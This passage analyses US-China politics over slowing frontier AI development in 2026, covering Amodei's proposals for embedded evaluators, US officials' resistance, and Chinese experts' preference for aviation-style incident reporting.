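The strongest calls for a slower pace have come from American AI companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence a treaty would need, but Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

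Trump has refused to slow down. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. He was more flexible afterwards, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent argued for continuing on security grounds, saying that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On that view, a pause would weaken American defences unless China's developers paused too.

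Amodei and Altman called for caution again on 30 November. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong that week rejected a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the pace should depend on evidence and market conditions, not on appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accepted that AI had begun to improve itself but did not favour slowing down.

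These experts, who do not speak for Xi, support cooperation with the United States on safety. Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory reporting of incidents. Washington and Beijing could adopt similar reporting rules without either giving up its place in the race, so shared monitoring is the most likely kind of deal for now. It would reduce the risk of accidental war, but a government that feared permanent defeat would still have a reason to attack.
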